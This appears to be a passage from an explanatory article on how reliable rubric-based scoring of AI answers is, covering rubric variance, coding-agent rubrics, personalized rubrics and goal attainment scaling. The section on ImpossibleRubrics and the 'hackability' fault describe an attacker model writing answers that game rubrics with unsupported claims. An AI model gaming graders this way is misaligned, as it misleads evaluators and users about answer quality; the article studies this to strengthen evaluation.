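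Measuring σ²ma takes more work because the same authors have to write rubrics for many prompts, so that a preference can show up repeatedly. They also have to write more than one rubric for at least some of the prompts. Otherwise, when two authors' rubrics for a prompt disagree, we can't tell whether the authors differ or whether either one would have written a different rubric on another day.

For individualized criteria, the second rubric must be for the same person. Nora's and Victor's rubrics differ on the formula because they want different things, and averaging over the two would remove the difference that the evaluation is supposed to capture. A second rubric for Nora could come from another author who read the same description of her wishes, or from Nora herself a few weeks later. Each pairing of a person and a prompt then replaces the prompt in the formulas.

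### Three rubrics for each coding task

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this design in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. A coding agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, a change to the program's code. Evaluators usually run tests on the patch, but many real projects have no suitable tests. Gerek and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explore the code as it stood before the change and write a rubric for each task, typically with about ten criteria weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then read each patch and marked each criterion as met or not met, without seeing the weights.

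They treat a rubric as a sample from the population of a task's requirements, which consists of everything the task demands of a patch that a reader could check from the description and the patch alone. A patch's true score is the weighted share of this population that it satisfies. Nobody writes out the whole population, so a rubric estimates that share from about ten requirements, much as an exam estimates a student's knowledge of a syllabus. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the patch met an estimated 80% of the requirements by weight, not that it has an 80% chance of working.

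The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The first is what Gerek and colleagues call item-sampling error, which occurs when a rubric omits requirements or contains criteria that don't belong, such as one that only a particular way of fixing the bug could meet. The second is rating error, which occurs when the judge gives a wrong verdict. Writing new rubrics for the same task reveals some of the item-sampling error. But when a language model writes them, the criteria aren't a random sample, and if the model always omits a requirement, new rubrics won't reveal the omission.

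The study of repeatability covered 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real programming problems. For each task, the team took four patches: the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring patches submitted by coding agents, and the reference patch, which is the fix the project adopted. The judge scored each patch five times under a fixed rubric. Claude then wrote three rubrics per task from identical instructions, and the judge scored the same 400 patches five times under each rubric.

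| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Rank agreement on a task's four patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.96 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

Replacing the rubric changed a patch's score about four times as much as judging it again with the same rubric, or roughly sixteen times as much in variance. The judge's inconsistency can't explain the difference, since the figures for new rubrics use averages of five judgments. Repeating only the judging would have made the scores look nearly perfectly reliable and missed the larger source of variation.

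The new rubrics looked much like the old ones. They averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria, and the share of the weight given to each of four broad categories differed by at most half a percentage point. But the particular criteria changed, which is a reason for caution about studies that only compare the text of rubrics. In *RubricRM* (2026), a model wrote five rubrics for each of a set of image tasks, and the criteria had an average similarity of 0.76 for generating images and 0.80 for editing them. The paper concludes that the rubrics are stable, but this analysis doesn't compare the scores they would give to the same images.

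### Harshness and interaction in these results

The standard deviation of 0.081 includes both harshness and interaction. If a new rubric lowered all four patches' scores by 0.1, the comparisons between patches would stay the same. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the patches, so harshness doesn't affect it. Correlation can also stay similar despite large differences in harshness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models scored the same 977 exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average harshness differed by up to 219 points, but the correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve.

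The fall in tau from 0.96 to about 0.74 is therefore evidence of a real interaction between patches and rubrics. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.96 would mean that two scorings order 2% of pairs differently, and a tau of 0.74 would mean that they order 13% differently. *GenRubric* (2026), which trains a model to write rubrics, also compares the model's rubrics with expert rubrics by the rankings they produce, because the two kinds may have different score ranges.

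Neither statistic gives the size of σ²mr:p. The square of 0.081 is about 0.007, a rough estimate of harshness and interaction together, so the invented 0.020 for the interaction alone would be high for this kind of task. Gerek and colleagues published their rubrics and the judge's verdicts, which should make it possible to calculate the components separately.

The four patches were also fairly easy to rank, because the team had chosen three of them to be far apart. On all 1,451 patches that agents had submitted for the 100 tasks, tau between two sets of rubrics was only 0.67 to 0.68. The judge scored those patches once under each rubric, so a little of that disagreement comes from the judging. A patch's score differed by an average of 0.11 between rubrics.

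The overall results were much steadier. The team measured how often the rubrics scored a patch that passed the project's tests above one that failed them on the same task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three sets of rubrics averaged 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 over the 77 tasks that had both kinds of patch. Results for individual tasks varied considerably more, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.74 between the sets. The formula for relative error predicts this when each task has a separately generated rubric, because one misleading rubric has little effect on an average over 77 tasks.

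That stability applies to telling passing patches from failing ones. The team also ranked 15 coding systems by the average score of their failing patches, and this ranking almost matched the test-based one (rank correlation 0.968). But it used one rubric per task, and the paper doesn't report whether the ranking held when the rubrics changed.

Claude wrote all three sets from the same instructions, so any preference it has would be present in every set. There are signs of such a preference among patches that passed the tests, where those that resembled the reference patch averaged 0.872 and those written differently averaged 0.777. The gap was widest for criteria about which parts of the code the patch changed, which suggests that some criteria described the reference solution even though other solutions would have worked. Claude may have seen that solution in training, or may have reached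 the same approach by reading the code.

A bonus for resembling the reference would help some systems more than others. Successful patches from two of the 15 systems reproduced an average of 51% and 78% of the reference's added lines, compared with 26% to 38% for the other systems. If the bonus is real, those two systems benefit from it repeatedly across tasks. The bonus would be part of σ²ma, and having Claude write more sets of rubrics, however many, would not reveal it.

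### When a new rubric changes the verdict

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) resampled rubrics for questions that the supplied documents cannot answer. One question asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contain no prevention trials, so an honest answer explains that no probability can be given. A language model writes a rubric for the question. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer makes claims the documents don't support and still scores at least as high as a fixed honest answer.

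The same rubric applies to both answers, so if it is equally harsh on both, the comparison doesn't change. If one rubric for a question fails and another works, either the rubrics reward different things or something else in the procedure changed.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 difficult questions. On 27 questions, some of its rubrics failed and others did not, so a verdict from a single rubric would have been unreliable on most of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three rubrics for each of 20 questions, and its three sets failed on 7, 7 and 6 questions. The verdict changed on three of the questions, which shows that a steady overall rate can hide changes in individual results, as in the coding study.

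The figure of 27 out of 45 would be too high for ordinary prompts, because Qin and colleagues chose questions on which rubrics had already failed for at least two of three models. Mixed results are also more likely with six rubrics per question than with three. With three, results were mixed on 7 of the 45 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 12 for Claude Haiku 4.5, although both models failed so often that there was less room for variation. The rubrics probably didn't cause every mixed result, since each new rubric also led to a new attack and new judgments, and 3 of 22 verdicts changed when the team repeated the procedure under identical conditions.

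When the models wrote new rubrics, failure rates fell from 71% to 63% for Opus, from 96% to 82% for Sonnet, and from 98% to 82% for Haiku. Some decline is expected, because choosing questions on which rubrics have failed partly selects for unlucky rubrics. The same can happen when benchmark designers form a "hard" subset from the lowest-scoring prompts. With one rubric per prompt, that subset will contain both hard prompts and ordinary prompts with harsh rubrics.

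### Rubrics by different authors

Most evidence about the effect of who writes a rubric comes from comparing rubrics written by models with those written by experts or other models. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) took 105 HealthBench prompts with expert rubrics and had three models each write a rubric for every prompt. Eight models then answered each prompt, and each answer was scored by the number of criteria it met, ignoring their weights. The answer rankings from the generated and expert rubrics agreed only moderately.

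In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra answered each prompt and then edited its answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. If the generated and expert rubrics had similar criteria, the edited answers should also have met more of the expert criteria. But edits based on Claude Opus 5's rubrics met only 11% of the expert criteria that the original answers had missed, and the gain with the other two models' rubrics was not clearly different from zero.

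By contrast, when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every criterion in a generated rubric, the answers also stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before. The generated and expert rubrics apparently share the basic criteria, which a good answer already meets, but differ on what would make that answer better. This fits the finding that 82% to 87% of edits made to meet a single generated criterion did not help the answer meet any new expert criterion.

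If two strong models both cover the basics, the gap between them depends on the extras, which is where the rubric authors disagree. The model-by-author interaction could then be largest among the models that people most want to compare. Skalnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers from other models, and for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, losses again carried over to the other rubric more than gains did. But they didn't check whether the rubric authors disagree more about the gaps between strong models than about other gaps. They also had only one rubric per author for each prompt, so some of the disagreement may be the ordinary variation that Gerek and colleagues found between rubrics by the same author.

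Language models also differ in the rubrics they write. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models wrote general rubrics for four kinds of text. For news summaries, with no examples to guide them, 80% of GPT-4o's distinct criteria matched something in the human rubric, compared with 40% for GPT-4o-mini. The models applied their own rubrics fairly consistently, but agreement across models was limited. Because each model judged with the rubric it had written, the disagreement could come from the rubrics, the judging or both. The models are also now old.

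When all the models under test are scored under the same rubrics, the rubrics' harshness can cancel out. Giving each model its own rubrics would add an error that this common practice avoids. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for the models under test, when they conclude from this work that it is a mistake to generate rubrics once and apply them to all models. The weakness is that the rubrics have a single author, and the remedy is to add rubrics by other authors and score every model under all of them.

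Who writes a rubric can also affect how consistently the judge applies it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a study that Gerek and colleagues built on, GPT-5 judged 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. Its verdict changed at least once on 2% of Claude's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. Some apparent judge errors may therefore come from vague criteria.

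Other results suggest that the choice of rubric sometimes matters little overall. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) generated a general rubric five times from different samples of human preferences and used each version to choose the better of two answers. The standard deviation of benchmark accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Every prompt shared the same rubric each time, so this stability didn't come from averaging over many rubrics. However, the same method produced all five rubrics, and the paper measured accuracy in choosing answers, which could stay constant while the gap between two particular models changed.

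Using several rubric authors instead of one has also produced only a small gain in the one direct comparison here. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tests rubrics for Yuanbao, a Chinese search engine, on 2,000 pairs of search results that people had compared. Rubrics generated by several models matched the human choice 79.3% of the time, against 77.7% for rubrics from a single model. Each percentage has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the benefit could be smaller or larger than it looks. The comparison also measures agreement with people, and a second rubric author could make a ranking of models more repeatable without improving that agreement.

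## Comparing scores earned under different rubrics

The harshness of a rubric cancels out of a comparison between two models only if both answer the same prompts and are graded with the same rubrics. Evaluations of personalized answers don't always meet that condition.

Suppose a company gives model A to 100 customers and model B to 100 others, and scores each answer under the rubric of the customer who received it. The earlier invented variances were 0.010 for the model-by-prompt interaction and 0.020 for the model-by-rubric interaction. Differences in difficulty and harshness no longer cancel, so they add, say, another 0.050. The variance of the gap between the two averages is then 2 × 0.080/100 = 0.0016, and the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × 0.04, or 0.078. It would be 0.048 if both models had answered the same 100 customers. Assigning customers at random at least stops harshness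 from systematically favoring either model. If customers choose for themselves and most accountants choose A, then A's average partly reflects how accountants write rubrics, and adding more customers won't remove that bias.

A rubric's harshness matters even more when comparing how well one model serves Nora and Victor. The rubric changes with the person, so a low average among accountants could mean bad answers or strict criteria. Pass marks have the same problem, because a score of 0.8 is easier to reach under some rubrics than others.

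### Why 0.8 for Nora isn't 0.8 for Victor

The 170-word answer to the mortgage question scored 0.80 under Nora's rubric, but no answer can score 0.80 under Victor's. His three positive criteria are worth 8, 6 and 6 points and his negative one is worth −2, so the three highest possible scores are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.70. With a pass mark of 0.8, an answer to Nora can miss either the word limit or the single worked figure and still pass, while an answer to Victor must meet all three positive criteria. Victor may be no more demanding than Nora, since he has fewer criteria and each one therefore counts for more.

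The criteria also differ in difficulty, which depends partly on how a model usually responds. A model that often adds tables easily meets one of Victor's criteria, but the tables lose it points under Nora's rubric.

Weights only divide one person's points among their criteria, so they don't make scores comparable across rubrics. If Victor cared twice as much as Nora about getting a good answer and doubled all his weights, every score under his rubric would stay the same.

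Criteria can also overlap, so that one fault is penalized twice. An answer that works through a second figure for Nora loses 3 points for that, and may also run past 150 words and lose another 4, lowering its score by 0.35 in total. The $188 criterion appears in both rubrics and is worth 8 of the 20 points in each. The two scores are directly comparable only on those 8 points.

### Goal attainment scaling

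Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients with the same disease need different things from a treatment. *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* (Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Drug trials for this disease often measured how far a boy could walk in six minutes, a measure that is useless for boys who already need a wheelchair.

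Goal attainment scaling gives each patient a personal scale instead. Kiresuk and Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. Before treatment starts, the patient and a clinician usually choose the goals together and describe possible results for each one, from −2 (the worst they think likely) to +2 (the best). The result they expect is 0. The descriptions must be specific enough for an independent observer to score the outcome. Gaasterland, Jansen van der Weide and colleagues (2019), in *Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure in rare disease trials*, give these examples for fictitious patients:

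| Goal | −2 | 0 (expected) | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook for me and my partner | Once a week or less | Three times a week | Five times a week or more |
| Watch a film at night without falling asleep | Stays awake for a 25-minute episode | Stays awake for a 50-minute episode | Stays awake for a two-hour film |

Cooking and staying awake have no common unit, but a 0 on either means that the patient did as well as expected. A formula then combines a patient's goals into one score:

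T = 50 + 10Σwᵢxᵢ / √((1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ(Σwᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the score on goal i, wᵢ is its weight, and ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, usually set to 0.3. The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum if each goal's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under those assumptions, T has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across patients.

For example, if a patient has three equally weighted goals and scores +1, +1 and 0, the weighted sum is 2. The denominator is √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = √4.8, or 2.19, so

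T = 50 + 20/2.19 ≈ 59

This patient did almost one standard deviation better than expected. The formula also adjusts for the number of goals. A patient with one goal who scores +1 gets 60, and a patient with three goals who scores +1 on each gets 64, because beating expectations three times is less likely than doing it once.

The assumptions can fail. *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* (2024) notes that the mean of 50 and standard deviation of 10 depend on setting goals without bias. In *Feasibility of Goal Attainment Scaling as a patient-reported outcome measure*, Stolee, Mallinson and colleagues (2023) followed 29 older patients who received only usual care. After six months, their average score was 45.9, with a standard deviation of 11.7. These figures are reasonably close to 50 and 10, but the sample is too small to test the assumptions well.

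Even the method's supporters don't use it to compare two individual patients. Gaasterland and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers can use the scores to measure a treatment's effect only by comparing the averages of randomized groups, because there is no reference population for interpreting a single score. They want patients to set their goals before randomization, so that knowing the treatment can't influence the goals. The company with two models could likewise collect each customer's criteria before randomly assigning a model. That would make the comparison of A with B fair, but it wouldn't show whether a 59 for Nora is as good as a 59 for Victor.

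### Agreement on the scale and agreement on the score

Two clinicians can give a patient the same score on a scale and still disagree about what the scale should have been. Most of the evidence is about scoring on a given scale rather than the choice of scale.

The 2016 review by Gaasterland and colleagues found 12 studies that reported agreement between raters. In a study of 45 geriatric patients, scores from a nurse and a multidisciplinary team had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, and a later study of geriatric patients found 0.93. But when a therapist and an assessor who didn't know which treatment the patients had received scored 29 neurological patients, the intraclass correlation was only 0.48. Their scores for the same patient could differ by about 25 points, or two and a half standard deviations on the T scale. The review also includes a 1978 study of family therapy in which two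 ratings had a correlation of 0.84 but matched exactly only 33% of the time.

There is far less evidence about agreement on the scales themselves. *Goal attainment scaling in paediatric rehabilitation* (2007), a review, found that no study had tested the reliability of the scales' content. One study in the 2016 review compared the goals that different people chose for 40 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia. Agreement was 43% between independent goal-setters and the patients' therapists, and 57% between the goal-setters and the staff who had first interviewed the patients, but the study did not report how these figures were calculated.

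More recent results look better. For eight of their patients, Stolee and colleagues had a second researcher write the scales from a recording and transcript of the interview. The two researchers chose the same goal areas for all eight patients, and discussion led to minor changes for two of them. May-Benson, Schoen and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-Rater Reliability of Goal Attainment Scaling with Children with Sensory Processing Disorder*, likewise found that two therapists wrote similar goals from the same interview with a parent. But sharing an interview removes a large source of variation. Another interviewer might have asked different questions and heard different goals, and Stolee and colleagues acknowledge that separate interviews might have produced greater differences.

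The quality of a scale also depends on who writes it. Alduraidi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Goal Attainment Scaling Among Occupational Therapy Students*, checked scales written by five students with three hours of training for the study. Each student's work met between 54.5% and 95.4% of the criteria on a quality checklist. The students often had trouble limiting a scale to one kind of change and describing observable behavior.

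### Easy goals and unequal steps

The most obvious objection to the method is that easy goals produce high scores. If a clinician expects too little, the patient gets a +1 for ordinary progress. Critics therefore say the score partly measures how well the clinician predicts. A company that tested its own model this way would have an incentive to set easy goals.

Independent experts can check the levels before treatment. The 2019 paper by Gaasterland and colleagues suggests having an expert rate each patient's goals and levels from 1 to 5 and treating an average of about 3.5 as adequate. In a study of 456 stroke patients covered by the 2016 review, three lead investigators checked the wording of each patient's main goal and found that only 40% of the goals met their standard for a clear description of everyday function. A second round raised this to 47%.

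Experts may also disagree about difficulty, the property that matters most here. The same review describes two samples of autism patients in which pairs of raters judged the written scales. In both samples, the raters agreed almost perfectly about whether the goals were measurable. For difficulty, the intraclass correlation was 0.96 in one sample and 0.59 in the other, where the 95% interval included zero.

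*Balance and Coordination Improvements in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) mentions another option, weighting each goal by its importance times its difficulty. This can't correct for a patient whose goals are all easy, because multiplying every weight by the same number changes the formula's numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves T unchanged. The weights only affect how much each goal counts relative to the same patient's other goals.

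Control goals offer a more direct check. Berry, Marceau and Lunn (2023), in *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, tested them with 25 women in residential treatment for substance use. Each woman chose two goals from a menu of 20, such as remembering to bring things she needed. As controls, the examiner picked two others at random and asked about them without presenting them as goals. For every goal, the woman reported her current level and the best she could realistically reach, and a calculator set the expected level between the two. For example, a woman who brought a pen and notepad to 5 of 10 weekly sessions would have an expected level of 8. The score therefore depends less on how well the clinician can predict, but it does depend on the woman's own estimate of her limits.

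Everyone started at −2, so a gain of two steps meant reaching the expected result. Women who took cognitive training gained a median of four steps on their chosen goals and two on the control goals. Women who didn't take it gained 2.5 on their chosen goals and 3 on the control goals, with no clear difference between the two. The untrained group thus exceeded the expected result on goals that nobody had asked them to pursue. Raw scores alone would have made the training seem more effective than it was, because living in the residential program may have helped everyone, or the expected levels may have been too low.

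The comparison with control goals removes much of this inflation if the two kinds of goal are equally easy to improve on. The evidence for the course itself is weak because the analysis included only ten treated women, who reported their own results. The course had also offered the women their chosen goals to use in one of its exercises, which probably increased the difference.

Another objection is that the formula treats the levels as numbers, when they only give an order. In the film example, going from −2 to 0 takes an extra 25 minutes awake, and going from 0 to +2 takes an extra 70. Experts can check whether the steps look equal, and Berry and colleagues used a rank-based test instead of T-scores. That only partly solves the problem, because they took the median of each woman's two goals. The median of two numbers is their average, so they still treated the levels as numbers. The usual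 rubric score relies on a similar assumption when it counts one criterion worth 8 points as equal to two worth 4.

### PrefDisco's common scale

PrefDisco, the benchmark with synthetic users, also gives score levels a shared meaning, but it starts from what a person prefers instead of what a clinician expects. Li and colleagues grade each attribute by how closely the answer matches the user's preferred value, with 5 as the best grade. If Nora wants little jargon and Victor wants a lot, a plain answer could get a 5 from her and a 1 from him. The total is the weighted average of the grades:

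PrefAlign = Σwⱼgⱼ(r, vⱼ)

Here r is the answer, and each attribute j has a preferred value vⱼ, a weight wⱼ and a grade gⱼ. An answer with grades of 5, 4 and 2 on attributes weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 4.1.

A grade of 5 therefore means "what this person wanted" for everybody, which is more useful for judging satisfaction than "as good as expected". The grades in between are less comparable because language models wrote the rubrics that define them, and Li and colleagues chose one of three models at random for each request. One model might have defined a 3 for Nora, while another with different standards defined a 3 for Victor. The grades also don't reflect how hard a preference is to satisfy.

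To account for that, Li and colleagues had each model answer in three conditions: knowing nothing about the user (the baseline), after asking the user questions, and with the user's full list of preferences (the oracle). They then rescaled the result:

NormAlign = 100 × (score after questions − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

A score of 0 means the questions did not improve the answer, and 100 means they helped as much as having the full list. In 61 of 210 model-task combinations (29%), the score was negative because asking questions made the answers fit the user less well.

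This rescaling assumes that the oracle answer shows how good an answer could have been, but the oracle answer depends on the model. Suppose models A and B both have a baseline of 3.0. A scores 3.5 after questions and 4.0 with the full list, for a NormAlign of 50. B scores 3.3 and 3.4, for a NormAlign of 75. The user would prefer A's answer, but B gets the higher NormAlign because it makes poor use of the full list. NormAlign also becomes unstable when the generic answer already suits the user, because the denominator is close to zero.

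### Adjusting the scores afterwards

The simplest way to correct existing scores is to centre them by subtracting the average score of all models under the same rubric. Suppose models A, B and C score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 under Nora's rubric, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0 under Victor's. The averages are 0.60 and 0.30, so A's centred scores are +0.20 under Nora's rubric and +0.30 under Victor's. Compared with the other models, A did better under Victor's rubric, even though its raw score was lower.

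Centring assumes that the same models, or equally good ones, answered every prompt. If only weak models had answered Victor, A's +0.30 would be less impressive. When all the models answered every prompt, centring doesn't change the gaps between their overall averages. Centred scores can't be used for a pass mark or to compare how well people are served, because each person's average is zero, even if every answer they received was bad.

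Comparing two answers under the same rubric avoids the need for an average. If A served Nora, the evaluators can have B answer her prompt too and score both answers under her criteria. This works well for single questions, but in a long conversation Nora might have replied differently to B. The size of a lead also still isn't comparable across people. A lead of 0.20 for Nora could come entirely from the word limit, and a lead of 0.30 for Victor from the table. Instead of adding up leads, evaluators can count the people for whom each model wins. Judges showed high agreement in the earlier experiment with pairwise judging, but a count of wins treats a tiny improvement the same as a huge one.

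Harshness can affect even this comparison. If a rubric is so easy that both models get full marks, or so hard that both get nothing, it hides any difference between them.

Item response theory tries to deal with difficulty directly. It is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each student. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to language-model judges. They make small changes to a judge's instructions and estimate how each version uses the rating scale, separately from the quality of the answers. The same mathematics could link rubrics, with criteria in place of questions and models in place of students. The probability that a model meets a criterion would be

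P(met) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the criterion, and α is how sharply the criterion separates strong models from weak ones. The models that answered both Nora and Victor provide the link. If nine out of ten of them meet Nora's word limit and only three produce Victor's table, the table is harder for those models.

The table below uses invented difficulties for a model with an ability of 1, sets α to 1 throughout and leaves out the negative criteria:

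| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance of meeting it | Expected points, Nora | Expected points, Victor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the $188 | −1 | 88% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Everyday words | −1 | 88% | 4.4 | – |
| Fewer than 150 words | 0 | 73% | 2.9 | – |
| Exactly one worked figure | 0 | 73% | 2.2 | – |
| Formula with symbols defined | 1 | 50% | – | 3.0 |
| Table of three or more rates | 2 | 27% | – | 1.6 |

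The same ability gives an expected score of 0.83 for Nora and 0.58 for Victor. Compared with these expected scores, 0.70 for Victor would be a better result than 0.80 for Nora.

The method relies on strong assumptions. In this form, it describes a model's ability with a single number, θ. But a model that always writes briefly will do well for Nora and badly for Victor, and no single θ can capture this model-by-rubric interaction. The theory also assumes that, once the model's ability is known, knowing whether it meets one criterion doesn't help predict whether it meets another. Nora's overlapping criteria on length and worked figures violate this assumption.

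The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle. An exam may have thousands of students, but a criterion in one person's rubric gets only one answer per model. If five out of ten models meet it, the standard error of that share is 0.16, so the estimated difficulty is very rough. If all ten meet it, the data show that it is easy but not how easy. Choi and colleagues describe a similar problem with judges that never use the lowest ratings, because the data then can't show where those ratings would begin.

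Item response theory also can't distinguish a demanding person from one whom the models serve badly. If models in general write poorly for accountants, both this method and centring treat Victor's criteria as hard and adjust his low scores upwards. That may be fair to the models, but Victor still has a bad answer. To find out whether he is worse served than Nora, we need a standard that doesn't depend on how the models did, such as a description of the minimum each person would accept, written before any model answers.

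## Whether a rubric states what the person wants

If every rubric written for Nora leaves out something she wants, writing more of them can't reveal the omission. We have to compare a rubric with what she wants to find it.

### Five errors in the mortgage rubrics

A rubric can leave out something the person cares about, include something they don't, weight the criteria wrongly, count one fault twice, or use words too vague for a judge to apply as the person would. The mortgage rubrics contain examples of all five problems.

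Neither rubric has a criterion about whether the loan has a fixed rate. If Nora's does, a rise in rates won't increase her payments until the fixed term ends. An answer that just tells her to find another $188 a month would then alarm her for no reason, but it could still score 20/20.

Nora never mentioned formulas or tables, so the penalty for them is based on the rubric author's guess about what she wants. She might not mind a two-line table of the old and new payments, but including one would lower an otherwise perfect score from 1.00 to 0.75. The penalty in Victor's rubric for explaining interest rates is also based on a guess, in this case from his job.

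The weights may not match what Nora wants either. A short answer in everyday words that works through one figure and gets it wrong scores 12/20, or 0.60. A correct answer in everyday words that is 160 words long and works through two figures scores 13/20, or 0.65. If Nora mainly wants the right number, a gap of 0.05 is far too small.

The rubric double counts when an answer to Nora calculates the payments at three rates in a table. The answer loses 5 points for the table and 3 for giving more than one worked figure, so one decision by the model lowers the score by 0.40.

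Finally, "everyday words" is vague. One judge might accept "principal" and another might not, which changes the score by 0.25. Even if all judges accepted the word, the criterion wouldn't match what Nora wants if she didn't understand it. A list of terms she had marked as unfamiliar would fix this.

### A catalogue of rubric faults

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists types of fault found in real rubrics. Three experts criticized 85 rubrics from five collections and grouped their complaints into types, starting from groups proposed by a language model. They stopped when further rubrics produced no new types. The paper's first version had eight types, and the current one has nine, divided into faults of reliability and validity.

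Five of the nine correspond to the errors above: missing criteria, misaligned criteria, miscalibrated weighting, redundant criteria and subjective language. The other four also occur in the mortgage rubrics:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded verification | The judge lacks what is needed to check a fact | "About $188" doesn't say whether $200 is close enough |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | Nora's second criterion covers both everyday words and explanations of terms |
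| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the request | Victor asked for a table, but the rubric demands at least three rates |
| Hackability | An answer can earn the points without being any better | A table for 5%, 5.01% and 5.02% satisfies Victor's criterion |

These definitions must change before they can apply to individualized criteria. Qi and colleagues compare a rubric with the prompt, and Nora's prompt doesn't mention a word limit. Their rule would treat the 150-word limit as a rigid criterion and therefore a fault, but it is correct for Nora.

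Experts make these mistakes too. In the paper's first version, 47% of human-written rubrics lacked a necessary criterion, compared with 37% of model-written ones. Criteria were misaligned or too rigid in 63% of human-written rubrics and 20% of model-written ones. But more of the model-written rubrics relied on subjective language, 87% compared with 53%.

For the current version, the team introduced known faults into expert-written rubrics, making 720 damaged rubrics. They then calculated 17 numerical signals for each, such as how essential a panel considered the criteria. A simple classifier identified the fault from these signals 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked to name the fault and 12.5% for guessing. The criteria's average relevance was misleading by itself, because merging several criteria into one raised it but made the rubric worse.

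Qi and colleagues checked the weights separately, because a wrong weight doesn't change the text of a criterion. They compared the weights in human-written rubrics with the panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to get more points. A language model played all the experts on the panel, so this is a disagreement between a model and the people who wrote the rubrics, and those people may have been right.

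### Rubrics written by models and by people

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much a poor choice of criteria affects the verdict. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Language models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with a rubric written by people.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
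|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |

Some results are below 50% because the team favored misleading pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The gap between the rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Still, each judge was the same model in all three conditions, so the 22 to 28 points it gained from a human rubric must come from the criteria. Writing more rubrics didn't help the models. Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

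The models' rubrics had both missing and unnecessary criteria. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced didn't match any human criterion. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, but some clearly led to bad verdicts. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3%.

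That example also shows why a RubricBench rubric can't substitute for what one person wants. Some people would rather see a worked example at an assumed rate than be asked a question. Two annotators wrote each rubric from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer kept what they agreed on and removed subjective criteria. This works well for finding requirements that most people share, but by design it removes the ones that distinguish Nora from Victor.

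### Expert rubrics and physicians' answers

A result from the HealthBench experiments by Skalnes and colleagues seems to cast doubt on expert rubrics as well. They repeated RubricRAG's comparison of physicians' answers with deliberately bad answers, which a small language model wrote to satisfy rubrics from unrelated prompts. On the 92 prompts with a physician's answer, the expert rubrics scored that answer higher only about 60% of the time.

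Either the rubrics miss what makes an answer good, or the labels "good" and "bad" are unreliable. The small model's ordinary answers met 58% of the expert criteria and its deliberately bad ones still met 41%, which is direct evidence that the bad answers weren't very bad. When Skalnes and colleagues tried the same instruction on eight models, the answers lost 9% to 37% of the criteria they had previously met, and most of the stronger models lost the least.

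The physicians' answers may not have been ideal either. A physician might write three useful sentences where a model covers ten points, and a long checklist favors the model. The scoring also ignored the weights, so an urgent warning counted no more than a minor courtesy. Ties, which are likely with about ten criteria per rubric, were grouped with the cases where the physician's answer scored lower. The remaining 40% therefore includes prompts where both answers scored the same.

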